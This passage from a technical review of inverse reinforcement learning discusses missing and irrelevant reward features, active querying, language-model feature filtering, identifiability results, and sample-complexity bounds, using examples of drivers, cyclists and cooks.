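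*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shifts the work from the person to the robot. The robot shows two trajectories and asks which one is better. To choose them, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative about the weights. Averaged over 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features, this method gave 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten than the standard method, which keeps everything it learned from the demonstrations. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions.

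The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. In simulations, explanations helped most with the first few questions. After that, when only one feature had been neglected, performance declined, because someone who considers only the distance to a person reveals nothing about how to trade it off against the distance to a laptop. One participant in the study was likewise unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

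Neither method can find a feature that isn't on the robot's list. In the matched town, the variance test would miss the problem even if lighting were on the list, because a driver who seeks out lit roads keeps both lighting and road type nearly constant. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variances of different features as independent, although features are often correlated.

But well-chosen questions can separate the two features. If a weight of 2 on road type and a weight of 2 on lighting start out equally likely, they stay equally likely after any number of trips in the matched town. If the robot instead asks the driver to choose between a dark main road and a lit side road, the driver picks the lit one 88% of the time. One such answer shifts the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favor of lighting, and two shift them to 55 to 1. A robot that looks for the most informative question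 would tend to choose this one, because the candidate rewards predict such different answers.

### Language models as a source of features

Language models, like people, can often guess what others care about in a task without seeing a demonstration. The models can write the list of features, as in work by Peng and colleagues (2024) that Merker and colleagues cite, or sort an existing list.

Merker and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant features. They added four distractors to the simulated table (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) and gave the robot a distance feature for each. People vary their distance from irrelevant objects freely, so the variance test alone would often flag these features as neglected. The extra features also raise the number of possible sets of neglected features from 16 to 256. The researchers described the task to GPT-5.2 and asked, about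 each feature separately, whether a typical person would expect ignoring it to lead to a clearly bad outcome. The robot then ran the variance test only on the features for which the model answered yes. In every condition, the robot with this filter did at least as well as robots that asked about random features.

In the later paper, Merker and colleagues used a language model's estimates as a softer constraint. The higher the estimated probability that a feature is irrelevant, the more strongly the robot's starting belief holds the feature's weight near zero, though in principle the person's answers can still change it. A version that used these estimates without correcting the belief about neglected features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one, so knowing which features to leave out accounts for part of the improvement.

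In the matched town, where the demonstrations can't distinguish lighting from road type, a language model can supply a prior. If it rates lighting as nine times as likely as road type to be what drivers care about, the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1. Every trip is equally probable under both explanations, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after 10,000 trips, and the learner chooses the lit side road when it has to decide. Because the demonstrations add no support to this guess, the learner would be just as confident, but wrong, about an unusual driver who prefers main roads and doesn't mind the dark.

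The filter has the same weakness. GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject a feature if its importance was unclear, so the filter may remove a feature that matters to someone with an uncommon preference, for example about the apple. The robot then never asks about it, even though the designer had included the right feature.

In the eight-route town, a language model could suggest that drivers care about lighting, which none of the other methods could do from road type alone. But someone would still have to mark the lit routes on the map before the learner could give lighting a weight. The experiments by Merker and colleagues don't test this ability, because the robot's list included the true features from the start.

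## Richer reward classes and the ambiguity they bring

A designer who worries about missing features could drop the feature list and give every option its own reward. The driver has eight routes to work, and eight separate values reproduce the driver's choices exactly, as did the network that was given each route's position on the map. But if the town opens a ninth route, a lit side road, the eight values contain no information about it, so the learner could predict any share of trips for it. A learner with the two correct features, road type and lighting, gives the ninth route the same reward as the other lit routes and predicts its true share, 18%.

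| Reward class | Divergence left with unlimited trips (nats) | Extra divergence after 1,000 trips (nats) | Predicted share of the ninth route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type only | 0.253 | 0.0005 | 7% |
| Road type and lighting | 0 | 0.001 | 18% |
| A separate value for each route | 0 | 0.0035 | Anything |

A reward class can have three separate problems: approximation error, estimation error and ambiguity. Approximation error is the misfit that remains with unlimited data because no member of the class is right. Estimation error comes from having finitely many demonstrations, and here it is the number of free weights divided by twice the number of trips. Eight values count as seven weights because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Enlarging a class never raises its approximation error, but it usually raises estimation error and ambiguity.

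### Every noisy policy has an exact explanation

At the extreme, the learner allows any reward on states and actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards then explain a given policy under the maximum causal entropy model. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π the model's policy and v its value function:

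R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s') | s, a].

Substituting v into the model's recursion confirms this. It gives Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[v(s')] = log π(a | s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so the soft maximum of Q over actions is v(s) + log 1 = v(s). So v solves the recursion, and exp(Q − v) returns π. No other solution exists, because each round of the recursion multiplies the largest gap between two candidates by at most γ.

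Setting v = 0 gives the reward log π, and every other reward consistent with the policy differs from it by potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. On a grid of 16,384 cells with four actions in each, the reward has 65,536 entries, and the policy places 49,152 independent constraints on them.

Since every such policy has an exact explanation, a poor fit can no longer reveal a wrong model. For the cook who always washes first, an unrestricted reward on the current activity assigns log ½ each to the moves to the sink and to the counter, which matches their frequencies exactly. Only the order of the moves would show that the state is missing information.

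*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes the free numbers with a normalization. The designer sets the average reward over some reference choice of actions in every state, for example by giving "do nothing" a reward of 0, which leaves exactly one reward. The paper shows that in the original environment, all the compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, so log π is enough to compare them. If the transitions or the discount factor change, the rewards no longer give the same differences, and the normalization has to be right.

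The noise also has two explanations. Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person gets a private bonus for each action at each step and always picks the action with the highest total reward, bonus included. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the model predicts the same behavior as maximum causal entropy. The learner therefore cannot use any record of states and actions to distinguish a careless person whose reward it knows in full from a perfectly consistent person whose reward has a missing feature that changes at every step.

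### Inferring the reward and the person's rationality together

These results take the model of choice as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the learner has to infer that too. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill and biases. For the cyclist who always takes the shaded route, all of these pairs fit:

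- a reward of 0 everywhere, with a planner that takes the shaded route whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for taking the shaded route and 0 otherwise, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for taking the shaded route and 0 otherwise, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

A planner that ignores its reward fits the observed behavior equally well whatever the reward is, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

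Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and reward. A pair that fits cannot be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The three pairs above add only a few instructions to a description of the policy, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases, they argue, is longer. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner flip it back also gives a pair with the opposite preferences and almost the same length. The argument depends on the programming language, and they concede that it fails in some contrived languages.

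Observing the person in more environments may not help, because a planner that seeks the worst outcome does so in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could supply. A feature list is such an assumption, but it doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, because if w·φ is in the span then so is −w·φ. Syed and Schapire's requirement that all weights be nonnegative does exclude it, if the designer has the signs right.

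### What a second environment adds

If the model of choice is fixed, a short feature list removes most of the ambiguity, because most changes of weights aren't potential shaping and so change the demonstrator's behavior. A learner without a feature list needs demonstrations of the same preferences under different conditions.

Suppose road A leads to town A and road B to town B, where trips end. A driver with β = 1 takes road A on 88% of trips, which is a log odds of 2. The driver may like the road, the town, or both, but the data determine only the sum r + t = 2, where r is the advantage of road A over road B and t is the advantage of town A over town B. If a diversion then swaps the destinations and the driver takes each road half the time, r − t = 0, so both advantages are 1.

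Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, at most one reward explains the behavior in both, up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a test for whether two environments differ enough. Each environment has its own version of the formula for R, with its own unknown values v. Setting the two versions equal yields one linear equation per state-action pair, in 2S unknowns for S states. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behavior, so the rank of the system can be at most 2S − 1. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1.

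If the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features that can represent a constant, the features add d columns and a second block of equations, and the required rank becomes 2S + d − 1. Dropping a feature never makes this rank condition harder to satisfy.

The rank test is fragile in practice because small errors in estimated transitions can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated transitions. Cao and colleagues add that the solution is stable only if the system's second-smallest singular value is not tiny compared with its largest.

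A learner cannot identify some rewards, however many demonstrators it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that no action affects, such as the weather. A reward for sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it never changes the demonstrators' choices. Not knowing this reward does no harm until the learner moves to an environment where actions can affect the variable.

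With extra environments, misfit can again reveal that the reward class is wrong. Suppose the driver at the fork earns 2 points for taking road A to town A and nothing for any other combination. The estimates r = t = 1 are wrong but reproduce both sets of choices exactly. If both roads now lead to town A, the learner predicts that the driver takes road A 73% of the time, but the driver takes it 88% of the time. No reward on roads and towns fits all three environments, so the third exposes an error that one or two of them could not.

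### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environments to collect them in. After a warm-up that visits each available environment in turn, the learner requests each demonstration in the environment where behavior is most sensitive to the least certain reward weights. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments then falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. Their bound for simply visiting the environments in turn grows with the number of environments.

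In experiments with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as visiting mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often picked mazes with no solution. If a demonstrator can't reach any goal and wanders evenly through the open cells, those cells must all be worth the same.

For environments outside the available set, there is a second error term for the weight directions that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. Villin and colleagues also cover the case where the demonstrator's noise differs from what the learner assumes, which adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

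All of this assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. The selection rule cannot add a missing feature, so choosing better towns would not have taught the driver's learner about lighting.

### How many demonstrations a larger class needs

The estimation cost is easiest to see in feature matching. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers from a range of width c misses its expected value by more than a with probability at most 2exp(−2ma²/c²). A feature between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and 1/(1−γ). So all k averages are within a of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

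m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2a²(1−γ)²).

Abbeel and Ng need the whole vector of averages to be close in Euclidean distance, so small errors in its k entries add up. Setting a = ε/(2√k) gives their bound, m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1−γ))². Syed and Schapire need only the largest single error to be small, because their weights add up to 1. Their features range from −1 to 1, which doubles c, and their bound is m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/(ε′(1−γ))². Without any misfit, ε′ is a third of ε, because they divide the tolerance among several sources of error.

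The table gives the sufficient numbers of demonstrations for a loss of at most 10% of the largest possible value, with 95% confidence.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 |
| 1,023 (all conjunctions of ten) | 2.2 million | 19,100 |

At a looser tolerance of 30%, Syed and Schapire's bound requires only about 1,200 demonstrations for 10 features and 1,700 for 100. They believe their count also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the larger numbers in Abbeel and Ng's bound probably reflect the proof more than the algorithm. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments worked with two minutes of data.

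Leaving out features can also raise the number of demonstrations required by Syed and Schapire's formula. Suppose ten features leave a representation error of 2% of the largest reward. This error uses up part of the tolerance, so ε′ shrinks and the requirement rises from 10,800 demonstrations to about 30,000. A hundred features that remove the error need 14,900. By this bound, the 90 extra features reduce the number of demonstrations required whenever they remove a representation error of more than about 0.75%.

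These counts don't measure ambiguity, because the feature-matching guarantee doesn't cover the weights. Suppose a learner with all 1,023 conjunctions as features watches a driver choose among 20 places. The choices depend only on the differences between the 20 rewards, so they constrain at most 19 directions of the weights, however many trips the driver makes. When the learner has to act somewhere new, the 1,004 or more unconstrained directions are often a bigger problem than sampling error.

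### Keeping every compatible reward

Instead of picking one reward, some methods keep the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the only linear reward left in this set is 0 everywhere if, at every step of the task, no hyperplane separates the features of the demonstrator's actions from those of the rejected actions. This happened with the driver who always took the middle lane when the lane number was the only feature. A feasible set that contains only this zero reward is therefore a sign that the assumption of optimality or the features are wrong.

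They replace this all-or-nothing test with a score that measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under a candidate reward. Suppose someone values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, and always eats the muffin. A candidate that assigns them 0.99, 1 and −1 scores 0.01, while one that assigns −1, −1 and 1 scores 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates, but a threshold between the two scores keeps the first, which is nearly correct. A candidate that assigns 0.99, −1 and 1 also scores 0.01, although it gives the soup the highest value. Because the demonstrations only show the person eating the muffin, no score based on them could distinguish this candidate from the nearly correct one.

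The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment, then estimates the score of any reward it is given. Estimating the feasible set itself requires demonstrations at least in proportion to the number of states, even when rewards and transitions are linear. With d features and H steps, CATY-IRL needs on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations to estimate scores within ε, regardless of the number of states.

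A threshold can also account for missing features. By the same residual argument as in the loss bound, a demonstrator who is optimal under the true reward is at most 2Hε_R short of optimal under the closest w·φ, so a threshold of that size keeps w·φ in the set. With 100 steps and ε_R = 0.05, the threshold is 10, when the largest possible total reward is 100. The designer has to know ε_R to set the threshold, and a threshold this wide also admits many bad rewards.

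Kim and colleagues intersect such sets across several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how suboptimal they are. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the joint set. They prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior, or if their combined limits rule out every badly wrong reward, the joint set approaches the set an optimal demonstrator would give. They also construct data on which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

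These recovery guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. Suppose three options are truly worth 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. One demonstrator always takes the first option, with a declared limit of 0.1 on how far it falls short of the best, and another always takes the second, with a declared limit of 0.3. The second option is actually 0.4 short, so the limits exclude the true reward. Other rewards, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, still satisfy both limits, so the set of remaining rewards isn't empty and doesn't reveal the mistake.

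### Choosing within the set

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing methods for acting under this ambiguity into best-case methods, which pick any compatible reward on the chance that it is the true one, worst-case methods, which minimize the largest possible loss, and average-case methods.

In the matched town, where every main road is lit and every side road is dark, a learner with both features can determine only that the two weights add up to 2. Suppose neither weight is negative, and roadworks leave a choice between a dark main road and a lit side road. A best-case learner might put all the weight on road type and take the main road, which loses 2 points if only lighting matters. A worst-case learner picks a road by coin flip and loses at most 1 point on average. An average-case learner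 that treats all splits of the weight as equally likely rates the two roads equally.

The average depends on the prior, and Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards favors some behaviors over others. For example, one exit at a fork might lead to town X and the other to a second fork, with towns Y and Z. If the three towns' rewards are independent and uniformly random, X is the best a third of the time, so before any data is seen, drivers are twice as likely to continue to the second fork as to turn off for X. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that favor no policy and compute the average of all compatible rewards, which they call the centroid. Planning with the centroid minimizes the average loss, because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

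For a demonstrator assumed to be optimal, the centroid is a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in every state the demonstrator visits. For a maximum entropy demonstrator, it is log π, the formula of Cao and colleagues with v = 0. So a learner that averages over all the rewards an unrestricted class allows ends up rewarding imitation. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions in a small grid, planning with the centroid largely repeated the demonstrated actions.

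They prove that a policy that is optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward in the original environment, if the demonstrator follows the assumed model of choice. Their rewards are unrestricted, so there is no feature list to get wrong. In the eight-route town, this reward handles the roadworks well, because log 22% for the lit side road is higher than log 3% for the dark main road, but it gives no information about the ninth route.

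### Many features or few

An argument for using few features is that the reward is easier to identify, generalizes to new options and fails visibly when it is wrong. The cyclist's ten irrelevant features, by contrast, could hide the fact that a relevant one is missing. Each extra feature also needs demonstrations in which it varies separately from the others, and a fixed dataset may not contain any such demonstrations.

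Milli and colleagues' results favor a long feature list. Extra features did their robot little harm in the long run, while missing ones could make it do worse than if it had simply obeyed. The demonstration counts also support a long list, at least for performance in the original environment. More importantly, a short list often hides ambiguity instead of removing it. In the matched town, a learner given only road type identifies a weight of exactly 2, but only because the designer has already ruled out lighting.

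Including too many features is usually better than including too few, because varied environments or a well-chosen question can resolve the resulting ambiguity, but no amount of data can make up for a missing feature. This advantage depends on the learner keeping track of which reward functions the demonstrations do not rule out.
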